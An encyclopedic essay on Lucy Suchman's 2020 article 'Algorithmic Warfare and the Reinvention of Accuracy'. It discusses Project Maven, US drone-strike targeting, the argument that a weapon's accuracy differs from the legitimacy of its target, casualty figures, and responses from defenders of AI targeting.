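# Lucy Suchman's critique of precision claims in algorithmic warfare

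## The article, the US drone campaign and Project Maven

*Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) is an article by Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University in England. It examines the US military's claims that its drone strikes are precise, and the Pentagon's plan to automate the analysis of drone video. "Algorithmic warfare" means using automated data analysis, now mostly machine learning, to find, rank or select targets. Suchman argues that talk of precision conflates whether a weapon hits what its operators aimed at with whether that person or object should have been a target. Better weapons help only with hitting the target, and she concludes that automating the analysis makes the choice of targets worse.

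That choice can go wrong in two ways, even when the missile lands exactly where its operators sent it. Analysts may mistake a farmer for a fighter, which is a failure of target identification. Or they may correctly apply a definition of "militant" that is itself vague, unlawful or unsuited to the people it is used to classify, in which case the category lacks validity.

*Critical Studies on Security* published the article online on 2 May 2020, as part of a special issue joining two academic fields. Scholars in critical security studies ask how governments and armies come to see certain people as threats, instead of taking the threats as given. Scholars in science and technology studies examine how particular people and institutions produce machines and scientific facts, and how those machines then affect the people around them. Suchman draws on feminist theory in both fields, chiefly to ask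 whose lives military technology devalues.

Suchman came to the subject from the computer industry. Her Lancaster University page, *Professor Lucy Suchman*, lists twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center and a 1987 book, *Plans and Situated Actions*, which argued that artificial intelligence research had a mistaken picture of human action. She was also a founding member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. With two colleagues from that group, Severo Ornstein and Brian Cantwell Smith, she wrote an assessment of *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to spend $600 million over five years on military AI. DARPA planned to build self-driving vehicles for the army, an automated assistant for air force pilots, and a battle management system for the navy.

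The three critics published their assessment in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted it. They pointed out that American warning systems had already reported a moonrise and a flock of geese as incoming missiles, and that people with common sense and enough time to use it had caught the errors. They said the plan rested on the hope of reliable decisions in situations where neither computers nor humans might be able to make them. They called war "a profoundly human political problem" with no technological solution, and Suchman closed her discussion of Project Maven with nearly the same words thirty-five years later.

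In the interview *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021), Suchman explains that moving to Lancaster let her return to an early interest in anti-militarism. She also says she has found no way to study the military as an anthropologist normally would, by spending long periods among the people concerned, mainly because she cannot get access. The 2020 article therefore draws on memoranda, speeches, press reports and other scholars' research, which are better evidence of what officials claim than of how analysts decide.

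### Strikes without a declared battlefield

The first US drone strike on people took place in Afghanistan in 2001. Suchman notes that it killed several people but missed its target, the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. In the years that followed, American aircraft attacked suspected militants in Afghanistan and Iraq, where US troops were openly at war, and in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where the United States had not declared war. The US government described these attacks as counterterrorism, while Suchman calls them "extrajudicial assassination", since no court had any part in them.

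Barack Obama's administration introduced targeting rules to protect civilians. In March 2017 Donald Trump's administration designated parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of "active hostilities", which exempted strikes there from the rules. Suchman cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom that tracked the campaign, which found that US counterterrorism strikes had doubled since Trump took office, while the government disclosed less about them.

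The central rule for any such attack is the principle of distinction, which requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians and combatants apart at all times and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule presupposes that soldiers can see the difference, and much of the law assumes that uniforms make it visible. Suchman recalls former defence secretary Robert McNamara's description of the chaos of American operations in Vietnam, given in Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War*. For her, Vietnam showed how little a military built to fight uniformed enemies can do against enemies who do not wear uniforms.

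According to Suchman, the US drone campaign came to rely largely on ethnic and behavioural profiling to infer who the enemy was. So-called signature strikes took this furthest. Operators attacked people whose names they might not know, because the people's movements, as seen in long-range surveillance, looked like those of militants.

The article also uses the legal concept of an "imminent threat", meaning an attack that is about to happen. Suchman writes that a lawful killing requires both adherence to distinction and the identification of an imminent threat. She argues that American practice stretched the second requirement until it demanded no evidence that anyone had even planned an attack on a particular American person or interest. It was enough to be associated with a category of people the military had defined as threatening. If she is right, the two requirements become one, and whether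 a killing counts as lawful depends on who defines the category and how.

### Project Maven and the Google protest

Drones that stay in the air for hours produce far more video than people can watch. In 2017 the Department of Defense described a workforce overwhelmed in part by "millions of hours of video". On 26 April of that year, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work signed a short memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Its stated objective for the new team was to turn the department's data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed".

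The team's first job was to supply software that would take over or assist the processing of video from smaller and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would organise people to label images and use the labels to train computer-vision programs that detect and classify objects and raise alerts. It would then fit the results into existing military systems in ninety-day rounds of work. If this went well, the team would move on to other areas of defence intelligence.

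Work's memorandum never mentions weapons or the selection of targets. Suchman's description of the detection software as "in support of weapons targeting" is her reading of the plan, and a reasonable one. Work asked for faster intelligence during an air campaign, and Suchman reports that the labelled video went to Air Force targeting operations. But drawing a box around a truck is a separate step from deciding to destroy it, and much of the later argument over Maven concerns what happens between the two.

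Google joined the project in late 2017, through a Virginia staffing company called ECS Federal. Few people knew of it until March 2018, when the press reported a debate on one of Google's internal mailing lists. The company's spokespeople said the software identified classes of objects and was for "non-offensive uses only". Suchman writes that the objects of interest soon turned out to include vehicles, buildings and people. More than 4,000 employees protested and about a dozen resigned (Cassella 2018, *Thousands of Google employees are worried their company will help create autonomous weapons*). The protesters argued in their petition that Google "should not be in the business of war".

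Academics joined the protest in May. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* reports that Suchman, Peter Asaro and Lilly Irani co-wrote an open letter that more than ninety researchers had signed at its release. The three also published an opinion piece in *The Guardian* on 16 May. The letter, ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, appeared under the name of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars to which Suchman belongs. It asked Google to end the Maven contract, to promise not to develop military technology or let the military use its customers' personal data, and to support a ban on autonomous weapons. By 25 June it had 1,179 signatures.

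The letter raises two concerns. The first is that commanders who come to trust the software will be tempted to cut back human review, and that armed drones may end up choosing targets alone. The second is about strikes that were already happening. The letter objects to signature strikes and to the practice of counting all adult men as militants, and says that such problems "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms". This is the central argument of the article Suchman published two years later. The article repeats the concern about autonomous weapons but relies on it less, with good reason, because it depends on a forecast. The objection to the categories applies even when a human makes every decision.

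Google announced on 1 June 2018 that it would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later it issued AI principles that included a pledge not to provide AI for weapon systems. In 2025 the company rewrote those principles and dropped the pledge. In *Thou shalt not kill, unless thou art an autonomous AI killing machine*, Fleischer (2025), a former Google employee, expresses disgust at the change.

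After Google withdrew, other companies took over the work, including Anduril, a defence start-up, and Palantir, a data-analysis firm whose Maven Smart System the US military now uses widely for targeting. An opinion piece in The Star, *Google's decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018), called the withdrawal a defeat for "the cause of limiting civilian casualties in war", arguing that software for interpreting video could make drone strikes more accurate. Suchman set out to challenge this claim. Whether it is true depends on whether "accurate" means that missiles land closer to their targets or that analysts less often misidentify the people there.

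### Inventing and reinventing accuracy

Her title is a response to that of *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of the guidance systems of American long-range nuclear missiles. These systems use inertial guidance, in which instruments measure the missile's acceleration and a computer calculates its position from those measurements, with no signal from outside. Accuracy here meant only that a missile fired from thousands of miles away should land close to a known military installation.

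According to Suchman, MacKenzie aimed to "uninvent" the accuracy of nuclear missiles as an indisputable fact. He showed that asserting it required test programmes, organisations to run them and interpret the results, and a doctrine of deterrence under which the figures mattered. The tests left uncertainties that no further testing could remove, because nobody could observe a missile on its intended flight without a nuclear war.

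Suchman adopts MacKenzie's method of asking how a claim of accuracy gets its evidence and who needs the claim to be true. MacKenzie questioned how well anyone knew where a missile would land, whereas Suchman mostly grants that a drone's missile lands where it should. She objects that in counterterrorism the word "accuracy" has spread from the weapon's aim to the choice of target, so that good evidence about aim is mistaken for evidence about choice. This shift is the "reinvention" of accuracy in her title. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, has since applied the phrase to state surveillance and the drone programme together.

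Suchman draws the distinction underlying her argument from two computer scientists who wrote in 1985 about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. One of them, David Parnas, had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and had no objection to defence research as such. That June he resigned from the panel advising the initiative on computing and submitted eight short essays with his letter. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he explained that the system would have to tell warheads from decoys when nobody could know the characteristics of either before the battle. Its programmers would have to build in assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy could change those weapons on the day of the battle. No one could test the whole system under realistic conditions, and the war would be over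 too quickly for anyone to repair it.

Smith, Suchman's co-author on the Strategic Computing critique, began *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) with a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The officials who met to assess the threat doubted it because the system was new, tensions were not especially high, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon, which its designers had not foreseen.

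Smith then asked whether it would have helped to prove the station's software correct. He meant program verification, which uses mathematics to show that a program does what its specification requires. But a specification describes a model of the world, and every model leaves things out. The model at Thule left out the moon. Mathematicians had an exact theory of how a program relates to its model, but Smith wrote that they had no theory of how the model relates to the world. A proof would have shown that the software handled radar echoes as specified, but it would not have prevented the alarm.

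Suchman restates this as the difference between assuring that a system follows its specification and asking whether the specification is valid for the world where the system will operate. In the drone campaign, the specification is the list of things and people to look for. A program may match its human labellers on every frame of video without anyone knowing whether the labels identify people who may lawfully be killed.

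Parnas's objection about testing is much weaker when applied to Maven, because the military can try video software in the field and revise it. It had already done so with footage from a small surveillance drone in the Middle East by the time of the academics' letter. His objection about assumptions holds up better, because people who wear no uniform can change their habits at least as easily as an enemy can change a decoy.

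Smith's distinction also applies to the drone campaign, but his moonrise example fits it less well. At Thule, missiles were either coming or not, and everyone would have known which within the hour. There may be no such fact about whether a man in a pickup truck is a "militant" if the people who use the word have never settled what it covers.

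## Suchman's argument that an accurate weapon does not make a legitimate target

Engineers state the accuracy of a bomb or missile as the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. *Theory of the drone 12*, a post by the geographer Derek Gregory on Geographical Imaginations, puts this radius at around 3,000 feet for bombing in the Second World War and says it has shrunk dramatically since. Nobody can measure the choice of targets this way on a test range, because someone would first have to establish who the people under the aim point were.

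Before Suchman, the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou objected in *A Theory of the Drone* (first published in French in 2013) that talk of precision confuses a weapon's technical precision with "its capacity to discriminate in the choice of targets" (quoted in *Drone Theory*, a Gulf News review of the book). Suchman made the same objection in 2020 without a citation. She quoted Chamayou's sentence on it in *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2022) and explicitly credited him with the observation in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (2025).

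Chamayou (2015) gives an example of the confusion in *Theorizing the Drone*. The Obama administration refused to disclose its criteria for putting people on its kill list. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave assurances that its procedures for identifying lawful targets were "extremely robust" and that advanced technologies had made targeting "even more precise". His statement leaves unclear whether the technology had made strikes more accurate or improved the selection of targets.

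Suppose, for illustration, that a weapon hits what its operators aim at 99% of the time, and that they choose a lawful target 60% of the time. If the weapon's accuracy doesn't depend on whether the target is lawful, 59.4% of shots hit a lawful target. A perfectly accurate weapon would raise that to 60%, while choosing lawful targets 70% of the time with the original weapon would raise it to 69.3%. Even establishing the 60% figure would require a sound definition of a lawful target to check the choices against.

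The sum leaves out bystanders, whose lives accuracy does save. A missile that hits the intended room spares the house next door, whoever is in the room. Suchman says little about this benefit, but it gives no reason to believe that the man in the room was a fighter.

### Situational awareness and the apparatus

"Situational awareness" is the military term for what a soldier needs to know before firing. Suchman takes the standard definition from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. In 1995 Endsley divided situational awareness into perceiving the elements of one's surroundings, understanding what they mean and predicting what they will do next. For example, a pilot notices an aircraft, recognises it as hostile and foresees its turn. Military analysts consider this awareness necessary for obeying the laws of war.

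Suchman objects that the definition treats the situation, including who is an enemy and who is a civilian, as a given that a soldier needs only enough information to recognise. Robert Work, who had signed the Maven memorandum, made the same assumption in 2021 when he said the aim was to ensure that "the commander's perceived reality equals actual reality". Endsley and her colleagues had told the Air Force in 1997 that people decide quickly by matching a scene to the nearest category they know, even if the match is inexact. Suchman reads this as anticipating the later turn to pattern-recognition software. Their account also suggests that an analyst who has learned to recognise a gathering of fighters, but has never seen a village council, will mistake a council for a gathering of fighters.

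Suchman contrasts Endsley's view with that of the physicist and feminist theorist Karen Barad. Light behaves as a wave in some experiments and as particles in others, so what physicists can say about it depends on how they arrange the experiment. Barad uses "apparatus" for the whole arrangement that draws a boundary between one thing and another, including the observer and any other people in it. Suchman calls the drone programme an "apparatus of recognition" in this sense, because its cameras, analysts, categories and procedures together make a man on a road appear as a threat.

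The US government's way of counting the dead could classify a farmer as a combatant. According to a 2012 *New York Times* report that Suchman cites, the Obama administration counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under that rule, a strike that kills only military-age men counts as a success by default, and the record of successes then supports the claim that the targeting works. Chamayou also mentions that people who believe a drone is hunting them move in zigzags, which an analyst trained to look for unusual movement may well find suspicious.

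Suchman also draws on Jon Lindsay, who served with a special operations task force in Iraq's Anbar province and later wrote an ethnographic account of it. He found that the unit's targeting reinforced its narrow view of the province and its preference for raids over dealing with people who had local influence. Few such accounts come from insiders, and his supports her argument better than the physics does.

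### Activity in place of identity

Activity-based intelligence is a method of finding suspects by their movements and connections instead of by a known identity. Letitia Long, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US government, argued for it in a 2013 article. She compared intelligence work to searching a global ocean for a constantly moving object that "might or might not be a fish", and that may belong to a school or be unrelated to the objects around it.

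Suchman replies that the metaphor implies that an object's identity is self-evident once someone has found it. Unlike a fish, which is a fish before anyone catches it, a man is a "militant" only under somebody's definition.

Long quoted Edwin Tse, a technologist at the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman, who wrote that where friend and enemy look alike, enemies become visible by their actions, and that motion is "the first indication of activity". Suchman points out that this reasoning substitutes movement for activity, and then a change between video frames for movement. Both substitutions suit the software, which can compare frames far more easily than it can determine why someone crossed a field, though that reason is usually what distinguishes a fighter from a farmer.

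Chamayou describes how analysts then log where a person goes, when, and whom he visits or telephones, until they have established his routine, or "pattern of life". They can use it to predict his movements, and they treat departures from it as suspicious. On 17 March 2011 an American strike hit a group of men in Datta Khel, Pakistan, who had "acted in a manner consistent with" militants linked to al-Qaeda. The men were holding a jirga, a traditional assembly, to settle a local dispute. Estimates of the number of civilians killed range from nineteen to thirty.

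Proponents of activity-based intelligence would say that Suchman has described only a small part of it. *Activity-Based Intelligence*, an article from the US military's National Defense University Press, defines the method as a way of combining many kinds of intelligence, including intercepted communications, human informants, imagery and social media. Analysts tag every item with a place and time, and combine the sources before examining any of them in detail. They favour no source in advance and keep old material in case it becomes relevant. The article's example is the chemical attack in Syria on 21 August 2013. American agencies had collected signs of the preparations over the previous three days but apparently failed to combine them in time. An informant's tip could have sent an imagery analyst back to activity that had looked routine.

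This is a fair correction, and the example suits the method because everyone agrees on what a chemical attack is. More sources help less when analysts are unsure what to look for, or when all the sources measure association. In September 2010 American officials announced the death of a Taliban leader in Afghanistan. According to Chamayou, the Americans had killed Zabet Amanullah, a civilian working on an election campaign, and nine other people. The analysts had relied on SIM card data, intercepted calls and charts of social networks. Special forces soldiers told the journalist Kate Clark that they had been "targeting the telephones". The charts record how often two phones are in contact, but a relative, a creditor and a comrade may all call equally often.

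### What a label can show

People labelled some 150,000 images by hand to train Project Maven's software, using 38 classes of object. The Defense Department has not published the list of classes, and it declared all 5,000 documents on Google's part in the work exempt from release. Suchman's best-known example of a label, "ISIS pickup truck", comes from a 2017 press report, while the figure of 38 classes comes from other reports. In 2020 she asked about the truck and the classes separately. Only *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* lists the truck among the classes. The phrase may have been a journalist's or an officer's shorthand.

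An image can show that something is a pickup truck, which anyone can check by looking at the truck, and it may show a mounted gun or a flag, but it cannot show who owns the truck or who has borrowed it since the image was taken. Nor can it show whether the driver joined the Islamic State, was forced to work for it or was passing through. A labeller who writes "ISIS" needs another source, such as an intelligence report or the district where the drone was flying. The program then learns to associate the word with whatever the trucks given that label had in common on screen, which might be only the make of truck and the colour of the desert.

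Engineers call the labelled examples "ground truth". As Suchman stresses, they use the same kind of labels to train the program and to score it, so a mistake shared by all the labellers counts as a correct answer. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, said that drawing boxes around objects and attaching coordinates to them was "really increasing situational awareness". His claim is plausible if situational awareness means knowing where objects such as trucks are.

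### Uruzgan and Kunduz

In 2010 American forces in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, killed 23 unarmed civilians after drone crews watched them on live video. The military investigated, and the *Los Angeles Times* obtained the transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations, which lets scholars trace how the mistake developed. Gregory, whose work Suchman relies on here, describes a scattered and fragile network of crews, analysts and soldiers, all intent on the "positive identification" of a threat to American troops on the ground. He argues that the video feeds made the crews feel close to those troops, while the people on the screen remained alien to them. The scholar Nasser Hussain adds that crews constantly hear their colleagues but hear nothing from the people below.

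Lauren Wilcox, a feminist scholar of security, concludes from the case that a more accurate picture is unlikely to prevent such mistakes when "the bodies are already perceived, or rather, felt to be dangerous". Uruzgan partly supports her, since persistent video was supposed to prevent misrecognition and did not. But this was a failure of target identification, because no defensible definition of a fighter covered these people, and better recognition would have saved them. Wilcox's prediction that the crews would have disregarded better evidence too is a psychological claim, and one strike is not enough evidence to settle it.

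A strike near Kunduz the year before is stronger evidence for that prediction. Suchman takes the case from the legal scholar Christiane Wilke. Taliban fighters had stolen two fuel trucks, which got stuck on a sandbank, and a large crowd gathered around them. The German commander, Colonel Georg Klein, obtained air support by declaring an imminent threat to troops in contact with the enemy, although there were no troops there. The American pilots had doubts and asked repeated questions, but the German controller told them that, according to intelligence, "everybody down there is hostile". The pilots dropped their bombs and killed more than a hundred people, the great majority of them arguably civilians. The commander's judgement of who was in the crowd had overridden the pilots' doubts.

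Poor images alone do cause some deaths. Chamayou reports that in April 2011 American drones failed to distinguish two Marines in full battle equipment from enemy fighters. Everyone involved agreed on what a Marine was, and sharper video might well have helped.

### Searching for something rare

Eric Schmidt, then chair of both the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board and Google's parent company, told a conference in November 2017 that machine learning needs huge numbers of examples. "The good news is terrorism is very rare", he said, which made it a much harder problem for AI than traffic. Schmidt meant that training data was scarce. Rarity also causes a second difficulty, which Suchman does not work out and which unlimited data would not solve.

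In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 100 are fighters and the rest are civilians. A program flags 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. It flags 90 fighters and 999 civilians, so about 8% of its 1,089 flags are correct. An official could truthfully describe this program as 99% accurate on civilians. For even half of its flags to be correct, the program would have to flag fewer than one civilian in a thousand.

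The result depends heavily on where the program searches. If 10,000 of the 100,000 were fighters, as might happen near a front line, about 91% of the people the same program flagged would be fighters. A further check can also improve the result in the first case. A reviewer with the same error rates, working from separate evidence, would pass 81 fighters and about ten others. But a reviewer who looks at the same video and phone records is likely to repeat many of the program's mistakes. The objection is therefore strongest against searching a whole population for suspects, as activity-based intelligence proposes, and weakest against recognising tanks on a battlefield.

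### The dead in Pakistan

Suchman tests the claim of precision against the US strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. She reports 3,341 people killed.

| Category | Killed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 190 | 5.7% |
| Other civilians | 534 | 16% |
| High-value targets | 52 | 1.6% |
| "Other" | 2,565 | 76.7% |

Suchman attributes the analysis to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, but the graphic she cites is *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, by the Californian design studio Pitch Interactive. The four categories are the studio's. The Bureau's *Graphic new visualisation for CIA's drone war in Pakistan* (2013) explains that the designers averaged the Bureau's casualty estimates and took the figures for high-value targets from a think tank, the New America Foundation. The Bureau counts only total deaths and civilian deaths. Its journalists say in *Our methodology* that they keep no tally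 of "militants", partly because the word has no accepted legal definition.

Pitch Interactive calls the category "other" a "very grey area". It says these people could be neighbours of a target, or "they may all be militants and a threat". Wesley Grubbs, who led the project, said in Popular Science's *Who Are The Casualties Of America's Drone Strikes?* that many of them were civilians, but he gave no count. He said that many bodies were beyond recognition or that reports conflicted. Scientific American's *Infographic Tool Offers a Detailed Look at 3,000 Deaths* reports that his team rejected the government's term for these men, "military combatants", as a "misrepresentation of the facts".

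The figures show that most of the dead were unidentified, not that most were civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism says that field reports describe most of the people killed as alleged militants, though such reports often come from officials with an interest in how the dead are classified. Columbia Law School researchers blame the uncertainty largely on the US government's refusal to release information.

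The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's attempt to name the dead narrows the gap a little. *Only 4% of drone victims in Pakistan named as al Qaeda members* (2014) reports that by October 2014 the Bureau had names for 704 of 2,379 people killed. The total of 2,379 is lower than Suchman's partly because the Bureau publishes its minimum counts. Sources described 295 of the 704 as members of an armed group, and 84 of those as members of al-Qaeda. The people named are not a random sample, so these proportions may not hold for the rest.

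Leaked CIA records matter more for Suchman's argument. The agency had listed hundreds of the people it killed only as Afghan or Pakistani fighters, or as "unknown". If it did not know who they were, it cannot have known how precise its choice of targets was. But all these deaths came before Maven began in 2017, so they are evidence about human analysts using drones and cannot show what automation does.

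### From flawed targeting to automated targeting

That gap in time weakens the article's boldest claim. After giving the Pakistan figures, Suchman writes that automating the analysis "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that are already discriminatory and indiscriminate. Her argument up to this point supports only the weaker claim that software that learns from the analysts' categories will not repair them. Such software would be no better than the analysts in that respect, but it might not be worse overall. For example, a program that reliably spotted children in a courtyard would save lives even under a bad definition of "militant".

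Suchman needs a further premise to get from "no better" to "worse", and she hints at several: that automation makes categories harder to change once an institution has built them into its systems, that it makes contestable judgements look like neutral calculation, and that it encourages commanders to mistake speed for validity. These are all plausible predictions about how organisations behave. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, she says there is now ample evidence that automated analysis amplifies the classifications built into its data, and offers Gaza as proof.

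The prediction about speed could hold even if the software made target selection more accurate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that analysts choose 100 targets and get 60 right, and that with software they choose 300 and get 80% right. Their accuracy has improved by a third, but the number of wrongly chosen targets has risen from 40 to 60. Whether something like this happens depends on what commanders do with the time they save. "Can only" is too strong, but evidence could confirm or refute the narrower claim that the software will have this effect if the army uses it to strike more.

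### Civilians, combatants and unstable categories

Suchman's other difficulty is that she seems to rely on the distinction she questions. She asks readers to doubt that categories such as "Islamic State militants" are "pre-existing and stable". Peace Science Digest's *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Counterterrorism and the Inescapable Fog of (Endless) War*, a summary of the article, interprets her as doubting any clear and stable distinction between armed combatants and unarmed civilians. But she also accuses the United States of violating the principle of distinction. If nobody is a civilian until some apparatus classifies them as one, it is hard to see whom the strikes wronged.

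Suchman's later work suggests a way to resolve this problem. In the 2022 article she criticises the law for struggling with people who are both civilian and combatant, or neither, and then uses the law's terms to say who probably died at Kunduz. By 2025 she calls the principle of distinction "crucial as a resource for legal accountability". These positions are consistent if people can invent a category and still apply it correctly or incorrectly. People invented tenancy, for example, but a court can still find that a landlord evicted a lawful tenant. Lawyers argue over what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, but the test concerns something the person did, whereas "militant", as American officials used it, could cover a man because of his age and where he was standing.

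Suchman's argument requires her to give up the more radical reading of Barad. To say that a strike killed a civilian, she has to accept that there was a fact about what he had been doing, regardless of how the drone's operators interpreted it. Her remedies also rely on such facts. She wants journalists to investigate on the ground and governments to presume everyone they kill innocent until they can prove otherwise.

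## Replies from defenders of AI targeting and from advocates of human control

John Brennan, Barack Obama's counterterrorism adviser, argued in his 30 April speech *The Ethics and Efficacy of the President's Counterterrorism Strategy* (2012) that no earlier weapon had allowed its users to distinguish more effectively between an al-Qaeda terrorist and innocent civilians. His reasons, included in WAMC's radio report *John Brennan Delivers Speech On Drone Ethics* (2012), were that drones spare bystanders far from the target whom heavier bombs would kill or injure, and that a pilot working from a safe distance "might actually have a clearer picture of the target and its surroundings".

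The remark about the clearer picture concerns what the pilot can see before firing, so it does not confuse a weapon's aim with the choice of target. A crew that is not under fire can wait for a child to leave the yard. But Mother Jones' *What Obama's Counterterrorism Chief Won't Say About Drone Strikes* (2012) pointed out that Brennan mostly defended strikes on specific al-Qaeda suspects and did not defend signature strikes. When a crew is looking for a named man, other evidence should already have established who he is, and the crew uses the camera to find him and check for bystanders. In a signature strike, the video is a large part of the evidence that the target is a militant at all, and a clearer picture does little to settle whether he is one.

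Brennan also compared drone strikes to surgery on a tumour. Fitzgerald cites a leaked Pentagon report in which nearly 90% of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets. Some of them may have been fighters, so the figure is not a count of civilians, but it is hard to reconcile with Brennan's comparison.

### Work's hypothesis

Robert Work made a similar case for software. After leaving the Pentagon, he became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired. In a January 2021 draft report, the commission advised the United States not to agree to a ban on autonomous weapons. Dastin and Dave reported in *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (2021) that Work expected such weapons to make fewer mistakes than people do.

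Suchman transcribed Work's fuller argument from a public session that February. He recalled that the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US military, had studied almost a thousand engagements in Afghanistan. He said misidentification caused half of the cases in which American forces hit a non-combatant or something else they were forbidden to attack, and humans had made all of those mistakes. He hypothesised that AI would identify targets better and so reduce both civilian deaths and attacks on friendly troops. He said this was still "to be proven", but called it "a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis".

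If the figure is right, a program that prevented a third of the misidentifications would prevent a sixth of the wrongful hits, as long as commanders did not order more attacks. That would be a large gain. Humans made all the mistakes, but this means little because they made every decision, including the correct ones.

The figure can also include only attacks that somebody has recognised as mistaken, which leaves out attacks on civilians whom the military counted as militants by default. Work's evidence therefore concerns failures to recognise targets under the definitions in use, and it cannot show that a definition is bad.

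The commission's March 2021 final report is less consistent about the uncertainty. The chapter on autonomous weapons says that increasingly accurate recognition systems have "the potential" to reduce misidentification. The chapter on future warfare drops the qualification and says that AI "will also increase accuracy of target identification and minimize collateral damage".

### The Kabul strike

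On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had mistaken an aid worker for an Islamic State bomber. It had not used Project Maven, its effort to put AI on drones' video feeds. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes a member of the Maven team who blamed Google's resistance for the deaths. He wrote on LinkedIn that the ten Afghans "would have been alive" if nobody had delayed the project.

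The history of the contract makes Google an odd company to blame. According to Kraus, Google's algorithms supported Maven in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company then maintained them for the military. That work stopped in early 2020, when Apple bought the second company.

The software also might not have changed the decision. A program that flagged a child near the car might well have stopped the launch. But it could not have told from the video that the driver worked for a charity, and missing that fact was the mistake that had put him under surveillance as a target.

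Another senior member of the team gave a stronger example, an American attack on friendly forces that he witnessed in 2011. He told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot", because it could have recognised patterns that the humans missed. Friendly fire suits his argument, since nobody disputes who counts as an American soldier. But he went too far when he added that "the machine can't be worse than a human". A Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives without explaining how. Kraus answers that AI can save lives by spotting civilians whom humans overlook, but he considers the net effect on civilian deaths unclear, partly because more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes.

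Defenders could extend their case from recognizing targets to defining them, arguing that automation could in principle make a bad definition of "militant" easier to find and correct. A lawyer could inspect the files containing a program's labels and training images, but not an idea of a suspicious gathering that exists only in an analyst's head. This would require access to the files, and in a short essay, *AI Aids the Pretense of Military "Precision"*, Suchman objects that neither the Pentagon nor allied militaries publish the details outsiders would need to assess whether their systems are valid.

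### Human failure as a reason for automation

Suchman replies directly to Work in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*. She describes his proposal as a familiar move in which "failures of humans become the justification for further automation". She considers it magical thinking to expect automated systems to overcome the limits of human knowledge when they have to learn from that same knowledge.

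This is true of some tasks but not others. People who label training images can study a frame for several minutes and compare it with other photographs, while an analyst on a night shift may have seconds. A program that learned from the labellers could therefore spot children more reliably than the analyst. But more time with the image would not help the labellers recognise a "militant".

Suchman also calls the hypothesis a leap of faith, although Work said it needed proof and accepted that the military must test such systems. Her better point is that the military's exercises use targets chosen in advance, so they can show whether a system finds those targets. To test Work's hypothesis, investigators would have to establish who had died in real strikes.

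Suchman then worked with two computer scientists to look for the same move in the Pentagon's research funding. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) searched 7,187 documents from calls for research proposals issued between 2007 and 2023. They found that the Pentagon repeatedly praised an existing technique, admitted that it did not yet work under realistic conditions, and offered money to fix this. They call this pattern the "one small problem" caveat. In a 2021 call, for example, the Pentagon praised the success at chess and Go of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, but doubted that it would apply to "problems of practical interest".

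Widder and colleagues give an example that is closely relevant to drone video. In 2010 DARPA asked for a "smart camera" that would recognise actions as well as objects, learn what was ordinary in a scene, raise an alert about anything unusual and predict what would happen next. In DARPA's illustration, a boy carrying a box walks towards a soldier, and the camera predicts that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues note that in a real conflict a soldier might shoot the boy.

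The pattern Widder and colleagues describe is real, but it proves less than they suggest. Any funder of research has to name an unsolved problem, and a call for cancer research would read much the same. The charge would be serious if no failure ever counted against a technique, but their own material contains a counterexample. In 2017 and 2018, several funding calls described the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, and some barred applicants from using it. The Pentagon changed its mind from about 2020. Widder and colleagues found no public military successes to explain the change, only calls that treated AI as inevitable while still listing its flaws.

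### Meaningful human control

Many lawyers and campaigners share Suchman's fears but seek a remedy in rules. A reply to the commission, published on the law and policy website Just Security, used Work's phrase to argue that there may instead be a moral imperative to exclude autonomous weapons that target humans directly. The Red Cross (ICRC) comes closest to Suchman's argument. As she reports, it objects that automated target identification amounts to killing people because they match a generalised profile.

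Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but have not agreed on a definition of them. In 2019 they agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force, according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021).

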